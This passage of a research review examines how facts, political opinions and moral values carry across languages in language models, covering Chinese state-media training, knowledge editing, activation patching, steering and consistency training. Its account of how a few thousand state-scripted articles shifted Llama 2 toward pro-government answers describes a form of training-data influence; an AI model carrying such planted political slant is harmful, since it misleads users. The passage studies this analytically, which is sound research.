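The training examples used the same prompt templates as the test, so the models may have learned how to answer this kind of questionnaire without acquiring a broader outlook. Weeber and colleagues checked this by asking the models for opinionated summaries on topics such as privatisation. The left-trained versions wrote the most left-leaning summaries. The right-trained versions wrote the least left-leaning ones, though even these usually leaned left. The researchers report only overall results for each model, so we can't tell whether the summaries shifted equally in every language.

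The experiment also covers only two fairly small models and five European languages, all with plenty of training text and written in the Latin alphabet. The training was only in English. Weeber and colleagues suggest that English may act as a model's "first language" and dominate the others, or that training in any language would spread just as well. Training the same models on French or German manifestos would help show which explanation is right.

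### Training a model on Chinese state media

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether opinions learned from Chinese text spread to other languages. They continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which they chose partly because its training data had included very little Chinese text, and so probably almost no Chinese state media.

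They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that follow a script from the central government
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages, without any that closely resembled state-coordinated articles

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then post-trained every version on the same 6,706 instructions and responses, nearly all in English. The baseline was a copy of Llama 2 with this post-training but no additional Chinese text.

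The test had 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answer with the baseline's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, the trained model should win about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% of the comparisons in Chinese. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the extra training used at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining.

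The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model and the model trained on 64,000 web pages both answered that it is. The model trained on scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The one trained on other state-controlled news denied that China is an autocracy and described its system as a hybrid.

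A win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much, so 80% could reflect many small shifts. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer, on its own, reflected well on China. Scripted articles again had the largest effect. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training had not simply made the model more positive about everything.

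The researchers then asked the models trained on scripted articles the same questions in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, which is the same language written in different characters, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. The three rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with the simplified Chinese training text. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones.

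The Japanese result suggests that a shared writing system matters more than a shared language family. Japanese isn't related to Chinese, but it uses many of the same characters. The word for China is 中国 in both Japanese and simplified Chinese, while in Korean it is normally written 중국. A Japanese question about China can therefore contain some of the same tokens that the scripted articles had linked with praise.

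Waight and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. The effect on Chinese answers shrank when they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, so later training in the same language can partly offset what a model learned in pretraining. They also point out that the models were trained on the state media after almost everything else, which probably increased its influence. In a commercial model, the same articles would be mixed with far more text.

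### The same questions in commercial models

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, but they found signs that the models had been trained on similar text. In CulturaX, a public collection of web pages used for training, 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped heavily with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the figure was as high as 24%. Commercial models also completed 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media when given the first half of each.

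The researchers next asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine assistants judged which answer in each pair was more favourable to its subject, without knowing which came from the Chinese question. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

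A second test used language models as judges and covered four commercial models:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The difference between languages was larger in the more capable model from each company. If models came to rely on a single set of opinions as they improved, the difference should have shrunk. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party produced the same pattern. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

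The commercial tests compare languages without changing anything, so they can't identify the cause. Waight and colleagues recognise that ordinary Chinese text may also be more favourable to China than English text is. To see whether the pattern went beyond China, they tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Models tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language than in English if the country had less press freedom. This is consistent with state media influencing the models, but countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. A model could also give different answers in two languages from the same information, as in Ki and colleagues' experiment.

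### Why opinions seem to travel further than facts

Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that opinions pass between languages more easily than facts do. But they differ in almost everything else as well:

| | Ifergan and colleagues | Weeber and colleagues | Waight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | One fact at a time | General political leaning | Attitude to China's government |
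| Language of the change | Each of 13 languages | English | Chinese |
| Size of the change | A targeted edit | 20,000 preference examples | 6,400 to 64,000 text examples |
| What counted as spread | The exact false answer | A shift in average opinion | A more favourable answer |
| Where it spread | Mostly within a script | All five languages, almost evenly | Most to languages with shared characters |

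Differences in script explain much of the contrast with the results of Weeber and colleagues, whose five languages all use the Latin alphabet. Facts also spread well between such languages. In Llama 2, the false answer introduced by an English edit appeared 59% of the time across English wordings and 54% to 56% of the time in French, Italian and Spanish, so it spread nearly as evenly as political opinions did. In Mistral the rate dropped more, from 57% in English to about 40%, but most of the effect still carried over.

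Differences in script don't explain why the results from Chinese vary. Ifergan and colleagues and Waight and colleagues both worked with Llama 2, in different sizes. In the smaller model, edits made in Chinese carried over to Japanese 4% of the time and to English 1% of the time. In the larger model, the attitude to China clearly shifted in Japanese and to some extent in English. Both experiments involved the same scripts, so the difference is more likely due to the method, the measure or the kind of content.

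The measures make opinions seem to transfer between languages more easily than facts. An edited fact counts as shared only if the model produces one particular false word, whereas a description of the Communist Party only has to be slightly more favorable than the one it is compared with. A weak influence from Chinese training could therefore shift many English answers about politics without being strong enough to make the model answer "Kyoto" instead of "London".

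How the researchers changed the models probably matters too. A targeted edit alters one association, usually from a single sentence. Training on thousands of examples that point in the same direction can change many parts of the model, including parts that several languages use. This may be why the facts Guo and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 with whole documents spread to other languages so much better than these edits did, although their test was also easier because it was multiple choice.

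The edits give little support to Weeber and colleagues' suggestion that English might have a special role as the language of training. In Mistral, 66% of edits made in Spanish carried over to English, while 41% of edits made in English carried over to Spanish. In Llama 2, the two rates were almost equal. A single fact evidently doesn't need to start in English to spread, although a general political outlook might be different.

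Opinions may also be easier than facts to share across languages because they depend less on names. A statement such as "taxes on the rich should rise" consists of common words that appear in many contexts in the training data for every major language, whereas a fact about a minor composer depends on recognising one name, which may look different in another script. However, further training changed the cultural values of Choenni and colleagues' models differently in different test languages, so opinions and values don't always transfer uniformly. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the subject matter or the choice of languages could explain why their results were much more uniform.

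None of these studies used the same method to change both facts and opinions. A direct comparison could train one model on Chinese articles that contain both invented facts and a consistent opinion, then test it in Japanese, English and Vietnamese. Vietnamese would be useful because it has borrowed many words from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet. Researchers would also need to score facts and opinions on the same scale, for example by how much the probability of each trained answer rises in each language.

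## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also look at the model's computation between a question and its answer to see whether an English question and its Chinese translation produce the same internal representations.

### How researchers read and replace activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama 2. After each layer, every piece of the text has a *hidden state*, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The model computes its next word from the last piece's hidden state after the final layer. The *logit lens* applies the same calculation to an earlier layer. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final state into a score for every word, the lens gives

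$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

where softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A researcher can then see at which layer "Ottawa" or 渥太华 becomes the most probable next word. The result is approximate, because the model doesn't normally turn its middle layers into words. It also has to come out as a word in some language, so "Ottawa" may only be the nearest match for a representation that belongs to no language in particular.

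*Activation patching* tests whether some of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) affect its answer. The researcher saves activations from a run on one prompt and copies them into a run on another. If activations from a question about France's capital change the answer to a question about Canada's capital to Paris, they carried information that affects the answer. Unlike knowledge editing, patching doesn't change the model's weights. *Steering*, a related method, adds a fixed list of numbers, called a *vector*, to the hidden states.

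*When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses patching to test for shared concepts. It averages a model's activations for one concept, such as a mill, over several pairs of languages, and inserts the average while the model is translating a different word between two other languages. If the model then writes the target language's word for mill, the concept's representation can't be specific to the languages it came from. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 patching study by Dumas and colleagues, which found that Llama 2 processes concepts and languages independently.

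### Three steps from question to answer

Wang and colleagues examined the internals of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 12 languages and a small BLOOM model in seven. They used 2,619 facts of 20 kinds and ended every question with "The answer is:" or its translation.

To work out what each layer does, they compared hidden states for pairs of questions, one in English and one in another language. The two questions were translations of each other, asked for the capitals of two different countries, or were unrelated.

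Around layer 9 of Llama 2, the unrelated questions became much less similar, while the two questions about capitals stayed close. The model evidently processed the "capital of" relation in much the same way in both languages. From layer 12, questions about different countries' capitals also moved apart, but translations of the same question stayed close. At this stage the logit lens showed the right answer rising in the rankings in both English and the question's language. From layer 28, even the translations diverged, and the English answer fell in the rankings while the answer in the question's language kept rising. BLOOM went through the same stages, with the switch at layer 19.

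The similarity figures are hard to interpret without comparing translated questions with unrelated ones. Translated questions reached a similarity of about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, but in Llama 2 most of the prompts also ended with the same colon, which could have raised the figure. Unrelated questions ended with that colon too, so it can't explain why translations stayed close for longer.

The middle layers favor some languages over others. The logit lens mostly produced English words in Llama 2's middle-to-upper layers, even for Chinese questions. In BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced across languages, it produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages written in the Latin alphabet.

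In the Chinese question about Canada's capital, 多伦多 (Toronto) overtakes "Ottawa" during this switch. The same happens with a Chinese question about West Germany's capital and a Spanish question about the Netherlands' capital. *PolyFact* (2026) found this failure in examples from another base model, and training for consistency reduced it.

This is what one store with language-specific steps predicts: the answers differ, although the model found the right city both times.

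Some causal evidence also suggests that language and content are separate. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), patched activations switched a model's output to English at a slightly earlier layer than the one where they began to transfer the content of their source text. The switch to English came at layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in a Gemma model and layer 18 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the order is more consistent across models than the exact depth.

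### How often the last step is to blame

Wang and colleagues call the switch the main point of failure, based on average curves and individual examples rather than a count of errors. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) counts the errors Llama-3.2-3B made on 2,862 facts in six languages. The model answered correctly 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first, so most errors began before the switch.

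The last step may account for a larger share of the errors in Wang and colleagues' study, which looked at questions the model got right in English. The errors in Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues' study can involve facts that the model doesn't know in any language.

A missing English answer didn't always mean that the model lacked the fact, though. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues built two steering vectors, one from the difference between translating a word and recalling a fact, and the other from prompts that included worked examples. Together, the vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and by nearly 38 in the weakest language. The researchers used the same vectors for every fact, so the vectors couldn't have supplied the answers. But they may have made lucky guesses more likely by pushing the model toward the right kind of answer.

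Wang and colleagues tried to correct the last step with a *linear shortcut*. For each language, they took 25 correctly answered questions of each kind and estimated a simple formula for getting from a late hidden state to the final one:

$$f(h_n) = W h_n + b \approx h_N$$

Here $n$ is layer 30 in Llama 2 and layer 21 in BLOOM, and $N$ is the final layer. The formula replaces the model's own computation after layer $n$. In the Canadian example, it produces the correct 渥太华. These are the overall results, with consistency measured by the overlap between correct answers in different languages:

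| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 71.5% | 76.1% | 70.4% | 75.5% |
| BLOOM | 43.2% | 51.7% | 54.2% | 60.3% |

Some of this improvement probably has nothing to do with switching languages, because English answers improved too. In Llama 2, where the answer is usually in English already, English accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.1%. In BLOOM, English gained 11.4 points, more than any other language. The shortcut also left most of the gap between languages in place. Llama 2's Chinese accuracy was 27.5 points below its English accuracy before the correction and 23.7 points below afterwards. A better correction might close more of the gap, but these results don't show that the last step causes most of it.

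### Where consistency is lost

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and replaced only the name with its equivalent in another language, such as Arabic or Tamil. At each layer, they used a version of RankC to compare the model's top candidates for the gap in the mixed-language sentence with those for the all-English sentence.

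In a Llama model with one billion parameters, consistency fell steadily through the layers when the name was in Arabic or Tamil. In one with eight billion, it began to recover in the middle layers and then dropped at the last layer. This looks like the failure that Wang and colleagues describe, but here the rest of the sentence was in English both times, so the model did not have to switch languages. Either the Arabic name itself made Arabic answers more likely, or the last layer causes inconsistency in some other way.

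Ai and colleagues then patched activations from the all-English sentence into the mixed one, in four or five layers of each model. This raised consistency in the smaller Llama model and in the larger models of two other types, but not in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In that model, they patched only layers 5, 10, 15, 18 and 20, well before the layer where consistency dropped.

Even a successful patch is limited evidence of a shared store. Activations from the English sentence may carry the English answer, which would make the two outputs more alike even if the languages shared nothing beforehand. Ai and colleagues also found that similar hidden states didn't reliably go with consistent answers, and they suggest that similarity may be necessary for consistency but isn't sufficient.

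Models trained on text that mixes languages, or trained to match words with their translations, were considerably more consistent across languages, especially for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Instruction training made no such difference to Llama 3.1.

### Moral structure before post-training

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts inside seven pretrained-only models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

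They gave each model about 200 scenarios per foundation, plus a comparison set about breaches of ordinary social convention. A vector for care, for example, is the average hidden state for the care scenarios minus the average for a contrasting set:

$$v_{\text{care}} = \bar{h}_{\text{care}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}$$

Yu and colleagues tested whether the vectors capture anything general by measuring their alignment with Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. All five vectors distinguished the relevant posts in all seven pretrained-only models, so the models had some moral structure before any training to follow instructions. The separation could be slight, since the threshold in each case was only that a relevant post scored higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

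Post-training changed this structure differently across models. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral-7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering with the vectors also changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, stronger steering produced a steadily larger change.

For a government adapting a model, this suggests that some of the base model's moral structure comes from its pretraining text and that post-training can modify it. But Yu and colleagues compared models from Western and Chinese developers using scenarios, posts and questionnaires in English, so the study can't show that languages share a core. A model could have an equally clear set of moral vectors in Chinese that are unrelated to the English ones.

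### Moving values between languages

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calls it an open question whether a steering vector taken from English text works on prompts in another language. There was already some evidence that it does for general values.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, started with about 26,000 real user questions in which values such as security, tradition or achievement might matter. They sorted the model's answers by whether they expressed a given value and calculated a vector from the difference. Then they added the English vectors to Qwen2.5-7B while it answered a questionnaire that describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to each of them. These are the average increases on its six-point scale:

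| Language of the questionnaire | Increase in the target value |
|---|---|
| English | 1.86 |
| Spanish | 2.13 |
| French | 2.05 |
| Chinese | 1.37 |
| Korean | 1.29 |

The English vectors had a large effect in every language. Vectors that increased agreement with any statement could produce the same pattern, but these also worked on translated dilemmas between two values, where they were only moderately less effective outside English.

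The weaker effect in Chinese and Korean may mean that these languages share less with English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) argues that if concepts were universal, interventions using any language should work equally well. It concludes that models also encode language-specific representations. But a model's starting score limits how far its questionnaire answers can rise, so some of the difference may come from the scale.

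In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors transfer in the other direction, from Chinese to English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 generate 19,200 dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Human reviewers kept 14,400 of these, which were then translated. Without steering, Mistral-7B's average support for these values was 63.6 in Chinese and 88.1 in English. Yet vectors from the Chinese dilemmas increased support in all five other languages. A model can therefore give different answers in two languages but respond to the same steering vector in both.

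Xu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of partial sharing between languages, but the shared part may not be specifically Chinese. In each dilemma, the alternative to the Chinese value puts short-term or personal gain first, so the vectors could simply represent the difference between public-spirited and selfish behaviour.

### When a model encodes a concept but barely uses it

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) show in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that a general mechanism can easily look like a moral one. They gave 14 models pairs of short English phrases that differed in one respect. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, while others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They used patching to identify, in each model, the ten attention heads (components that bring in information from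 earlier in the text) that most affected moral judgments.

Removing the output of these heads weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, whether the judgment was about morality or something like etiquette. Many of the internal features that seemed to detect moral content were mainly detecting the word "morally" in the prompt.

The models distinguished moral questions from the others. When asked what kind of standard a phrase involved, they agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues could also read this distinction clearly from the hidden states of eight smaller models. But seven of those models made little use of it in reaching a verdict, since removing or replacing it weakened their preference for the morally better phrase by only 2% to 11%.

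Similar activations in English and Chinese don't show that a model uses them to reach its verdict in either language. Steering is stronger evidence because it changes the answer, but a large artificial change to the activations can affect a model in ways that its ordinary reasoning doesn't. A more demanding test would remove a concept found in Chinese, such as justice, and check whether English verdicts changed, with questions about manners and prudence for comparison. If removing "justice" also changed verdicts about rudeness, the two languages might share a general way of judging conduct without sharing a concept of justice.

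## Facts before and after a model is trained further in a new language

Training a model further in a new language can change nearly every weight, so it is a cruder test of whether languages share knowledge than editing a fact. But it shows what happens to facts the original model had learned.

### Two models extended to Chinese and Hebrew

Ifergan and colleagues included two such pairs in their editing study: Llama 2 7B with its Chinese extension, and Mistral 7B with its Hebrew one. Both extensions' developers had continued pretraining the original model on English and the new language, and had added word pieces for that language to the model's vocabulary.

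| | Llama 2 → Chinese extension | Mistral → Hebrew extension |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the new language | 7% → 10% | 3% → 18% |
| Accuracy in English | 17% → 5% | 31% → 10% |
| Facts right in English that are also right in the new language | 5% → 22% | 2% → 18% |
| Facts right in the new language that are also right in English | 15% → 12% | 35% → 13% |
| English edits that reach the new language | 1% → 4% | 1% → 6% |
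| New-language edits that reach English | 1% → 2% | 2% → 10% |

The "before" figures are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages that Ifergan and colleagues give beside each new value, as in "4 (400%↑)". Each percentage turns out to be the new value as a share of the old one. The resulting starting accuracies are lower than those in the study's main results, which list Llama 2 at 11% in Chinese and 27% in English. Compared with the main results, the Chinese extension, at 10%, gained nothing in Chinese. The Hebrew gain and both English losses are large whichever starting figures are used.

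The percentages make the rise in sharing look larger than it is. In the row for Chinese, the share of English edits that reached Chinese rose from 1% to 4%, while the success rate of English edits in English itself fell from 84% to 81%. Both figures moved by three points, but the first change appears as 400% with an upward arrow and the second as 96% with a downward arrow. The first ratio is so high only because the share started near zero. Rounding also makes it unreliable, since changes from 1.4% to 3.6% and from 0.6% to 4.4% would both appear as 1% to 4%. About 96 of every 100 English edits still had no effect in Chinese.

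The rise in agreement from English to Chinese is misleading for a different reason. It happened mainly because Llama 2 got fewer facts right in English after the extension, while the share it got right in both languages hardly grew. Before the extension, it got 17% of the facts right in English and 5% of those right in Chinese too, which is about 0.9% of all the facts. Afterwards, it got 5% right in English and 22% of those right in Chinese too, or about 1.1%.

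### Learned, newly reachable and lost

A single accuracy score mixes three changes. The model may learn a fact from the new text, become able to recall in the new language a fact it already had in English, or lose a fact it had before. Testing the model in both languages, before and after the further training, helps separate these changes.

The questions below come from *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024), a trivia test in Basque and English, but the pattern of answers is invented.

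| Question | Base, English | Base, Basque | Adapted, English | Adapted, Basque | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the pelota champion Julian Retegi born? | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Learned, in both languages |
| Where does the dance "Axuri Beltza" come from? | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Learned, in Basque only |
| Who wrote the music for James Bond? | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Newly reachable |
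| What does Marilyn Monroe play in *Some Like It Hot*? | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Lost |
| Which country has won the most World Cups? | Right | Right | Right | Right | Kept |

The model scores three out of five in English both before and after the further training, although it has learned one fact and lost another. Its Basque score rises from one to four, but only two of those three gains are new knowledge.

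The labels are still provisional. A better prompt might bring back an answer labeled "lost", and the model may have learned the James Bond answer from a Basque newspaper rather than carrying it over from English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) has a design that could distinguish new learning from transfer. It takes a model trained only on English and continues its pretraining on several versions of a Persian corpus, each with different material removed. If a model can answer a question in Persian although the answer is missing from its Persian text, the fact must have come from English.

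Etxaniz and colleagues ran the full comparison on Llama 2 and Latxa, a family of models made by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on Basque text. Half the questions are about the Basque Country and half about the wider world. Each question has three options, so guessing scores 33%.

| Questions | Language | Llama 2 7B → Latxa | Llama 2 70B → Latxa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque topics | English | 41.5% → 47.7% | 49.2% → 62.6% |
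| Basque topics | Basque | 34.9% → 49.5% | 37.4% → 64.9% |
| World topics | English | 64.3% → 53.3% | 77.7% → 73.6% |
| World topics | Basque | 37.1% → 50.8% | 54.2% → 72.2% |

The results show all three changes. The larger model learned a good deal about the Basque Country from Basque text and could use it in English, where its score on those topics rose by 13 points. Its Basque score on world topics rose by 18 points, almost to the level of its English score, as one would expect if it could now recall in Basque the facts Llama 2 had learned from English text. It also lost some world knowledge in English. The smaller model lost much more, and its English results got worse overall.

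This is better evidence of sharing than the Chinese and Hebrew extensions provide, though Basque shares an alphabet with English. The sharing was also incomplete, since at all three model sizes tested, Latxa did slightly better in Basque on Basque topics and slightly better in English on world topics.

Translation quality affected the score more than the language of the questions did. The 70-billion-parameter Latxa scored 64.9% on the Basque topics in Basque and 62.6% on a professional English translation. When Etxaniz and colleagues used a machine translation instead, it scored 46.3%. A researcher with the machine translation alone would have concluded that the model could use most of its new knowledge only in Basque.

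*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge* (2025) found a similar transfer in models that first learned English and then a second language. Cultural knowledge passed in both directions between English and Chinese or Korean. Between English and Tibetan or Mongolian, which have far less text, it passed mainly into English.

Averages like these give only the net change, because gains and losses on different questions cancel out. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) tracked individual questions about Sweden as a Llama model was adapted to Swedish. The original model answered 257 correctly, and the adapted model failed on 92 of those. The remaining 165 made up only 55% of the adapted model's correct answers, so it answered about 299 correctly, including 134 that the original had missed. In total, about 226 results changed, for a net gain of about 42. Some of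 these changes are probably ordinary variation in the models' answers, and a baseline using paraphrased questions would show how much.

### Keeping English in the training text

Developers often mix English into the new-language training text to protect what a model already knows. Fujii and colleagues, who built the Japanese Swallow models on Llama 2, reported in 2024 that this preserves English performance. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found that it also helps the new language. They adapted several models to Basque, and one to Arabic and Indonesian, with and without 20% English in the training text.

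The versions trained further with and without English in the mix became about equally good at predicting text in the new language, but the version with English did better on exams and trivia every time. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score in Basque rose from 29.5% to 42.5% with English and to 35.2% without it. For Llama 3.1, which was already much better at Basque, the difference was less than a percentage point.

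The cause was mostly that the models became worse at working out a task from examples, which the exams relied on, rather than that they lost facts. Elhady and colleagues gave the models small puzzles without any words, such as picking the largest of three numbers after seeing a few solved examples. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on Basque alone, its score on these puzzles fell from 45% to nearly zero within the first few steps and recovered only to 20%. Including English text in just the first tenth of the training prevented most of the damage in Basque.

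This makes the English losses in the Chinese and Hebrew extensions harder to interpret. Ifergan and colleagues put three solved examples before each question, so a model that had become worse at using examples would score lower even if it had lost no facts. The training text for both extensions included English, which should have limited any decline in using examples, but the study doesn't test for one.

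*PolyFact* reports a clearer case of facts that seem lost on one test but not on another. It continued the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on translated TED talks in 12 languages. The model's accuracy hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, but it fell from 24.6% to 17.1% when the model had to write the answer itself. The same training lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on both tests, again more on written answers. *PolyFact* explains these results by arguing that the training disrupted how the models produce answers but left most of their knowledge in place. Choosing among options is easier than recalling an answer, but this explanation fits the OLMo-2 results well.

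*Specializing Without Forgetting* (Ahuja and Blevins, 2026) provides some evidence about where in a model the damage occurs. Ahuja and Blevins adapted a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to five language families, then moved the weights of selected layers back towards their original values. Doing this to the middle layers recovered the most reading comprehension. Other studies find the most overlap between languages in those layers, so a developer who protects them may also be protecting whatever the languages share. However, Ahuja and Blevins tested comprehension and translation, not recall of facts.

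### Training a model to agree with itself

Some developers now train for cross-lingual consistency directly. In March 2026, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduced *direct consistency optimisation* (DCO). It takes a question in two languages, with the same candidate answers, and moves the model towards a combination of its own two sets of probabilities. For a Chinese question and its English translation, the target is

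$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{Chinese}) \propto p(\text{answer} \mid \text{Chinese}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{English})^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly Chinese follows English. A matching formula, with its own $\beta$, applies to the English question. Suppose a model gives Ottawa 90% and Toronto 10% in English, but Ottawa 40% and Toronto 60% in Chinese. With $\beta = 1$ the products are 0.36 and 0.06, so Ottawa gets 86% in both languages after the training.

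DCO favors the answer from the language in which the model is more confident, without any label marking Ottawa as correct. This helps because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On a test of factual associations, DCO raised Llama 3.1's average accuracy outside English from 35.8% to 53.4%, and its English accuracy from 61.2% to 68.4%. Much of the gain outside English probably consists of facts the model could already produce in English.

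Consistency can also rise while a model gets worse. Liu, Qi and colleagues varied $\beta$ for English and Swahili on general-knowledge questions, starting from a consistency score of 49.4:

| Setting | Consistency afterwards | English accuracy (points) | Swahili accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English follows Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili follows English | 56.6 | About the same | +4.2 |

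The most consistent model is the one that lost almost 12 points in English and gained next to nothing in Swahili.

*PolyFact*, from June 2026, compares DCO with three other methods on nearly 60,000 facts in 12 languages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on the right answer in each language separately. *CM-Align* uses the model's English answers as the standard for the other languages. The researchers' own method, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus when all 12 languages are right. These are the changes in points, for OLMo-2 first and Qwen2.5 second:

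| Method | Multiple-choice accuracy, better-resourced languages | Consistency (RankC) | Written answers in ten languages not used in the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 / +6.9 | −0.6 / +3.3 | −0.3 / +4.1 |
| DCO | +0.9 / +5.2 | +5.9 / +5.9 | +4.0 / +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 / +2.9 | +1.6 / +1.1 | +8.9 / +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 / +5.2 | −0.1 / +1.6 | +5.9 / +8.2 |

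Supervised fine-tuning gives the highest accuracy and DCO the highest consistency, while the best method for written answers in new languages depends on the base model. OLMo-2 was trained mainly on English text, which may be why it gained most from using English as the standard.

Reinforcement learning raised OLMo-2's accuracy on written answers by about 13 percentage points in Arabic, 11 in English, 9 in Japanese and 5 in Chinese. English started at 62.9% and Chinese at 9.8%, so the gap between them grew. *PolyFact* reports that the training narrowed the spread between the model's strongest and weakest languages, based on relative gains of 162% in Arabic, 107% in Japanese, 55% in Chinese and 17% in English. These percentages can mislead because the same gain in points is a larger percentage for a language that starts with lower accuracy.

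Agreement across languages is weaker evidence of a shared core when a model has been trained to agree, as with DCO. The DCO formula needs only two sets of probabilities, and it would work just as well if they came from separate English and Chinese stores of facts. Even shared mistakes lose much of their value as evidence, because they can also increase with this training. After DCO, the share of questions that OLMo-2 got right in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, and the share it got consistently wrong in all 12 rose from 1.5% to 4.1%.

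Effects beyond the training questions are more informative. Liu, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 microeconomics questions and tested it on other subjects. In anatomy, consistency across languages rose by 11 points and accuracy outside English by 4. Economics questions can't have taught the model anatomy, so it must already have had some of those answers, or a way of reaching them from English. It may also simply have learned to answer multiple-choice questions more steadily, which would explain why consistency rose much more than accuracy.

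A researcher could use Ifergan and colleagues' editing test to edit facts in English before and after consistency training and measure what percentage of the edits carry over to Chinese. If the percentage rose, the training would have created new sharing between the languages or opened a route to an existing store of facts. If it stayed near 1% while the answers came to agree, the training would only have made the outputs match.

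Liu, Qi and colleagues warn that enforcing strict consistency across languages could erase legitimate differences between cultures. The method cannot distinguish an error about Canada's capital from a real disagreement about what children owe their parents, and in both cases it would favour the answer from the language in which the model is more confident.

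## Values in regional models compared with the models they were built from

Further training can teach a model about a country without bringing its opinions closer to those of the people who live there. Researchers can measure a regional model's distance from local opinion by comparing its answers with a survey of local people. They can also ask the regional model and its base model the same questions to see how many answers the further training left unchanged.

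An adapted model can be as far from Indian opinion as its base model and still answer most questions differently. Suppose each model sides with the Indian majority on 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The adapted model may have kept all 100 of the base model's answers or changed as many as 80.

### Six Indian models

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for India with six global ones, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Four of the Indian models have a known base among the global six:

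| Indian model | Parameters | Built on | Compared with its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 24 billion | Mistral 3.1 | Yes |
| Airavata | 7 billion | Llama 2 | Yes |
| Gajendra | 7 billion | Llama 2 | Yes |
| Aryabhatta | 8 billion | Gemma | Yes |
| Nanda | 10 billion | Llama 3, going by the title of its technical report | No |
| Krutrim-2 | 12 billion | Possibly nothing: it "seems" to have been trained from scratch | No |

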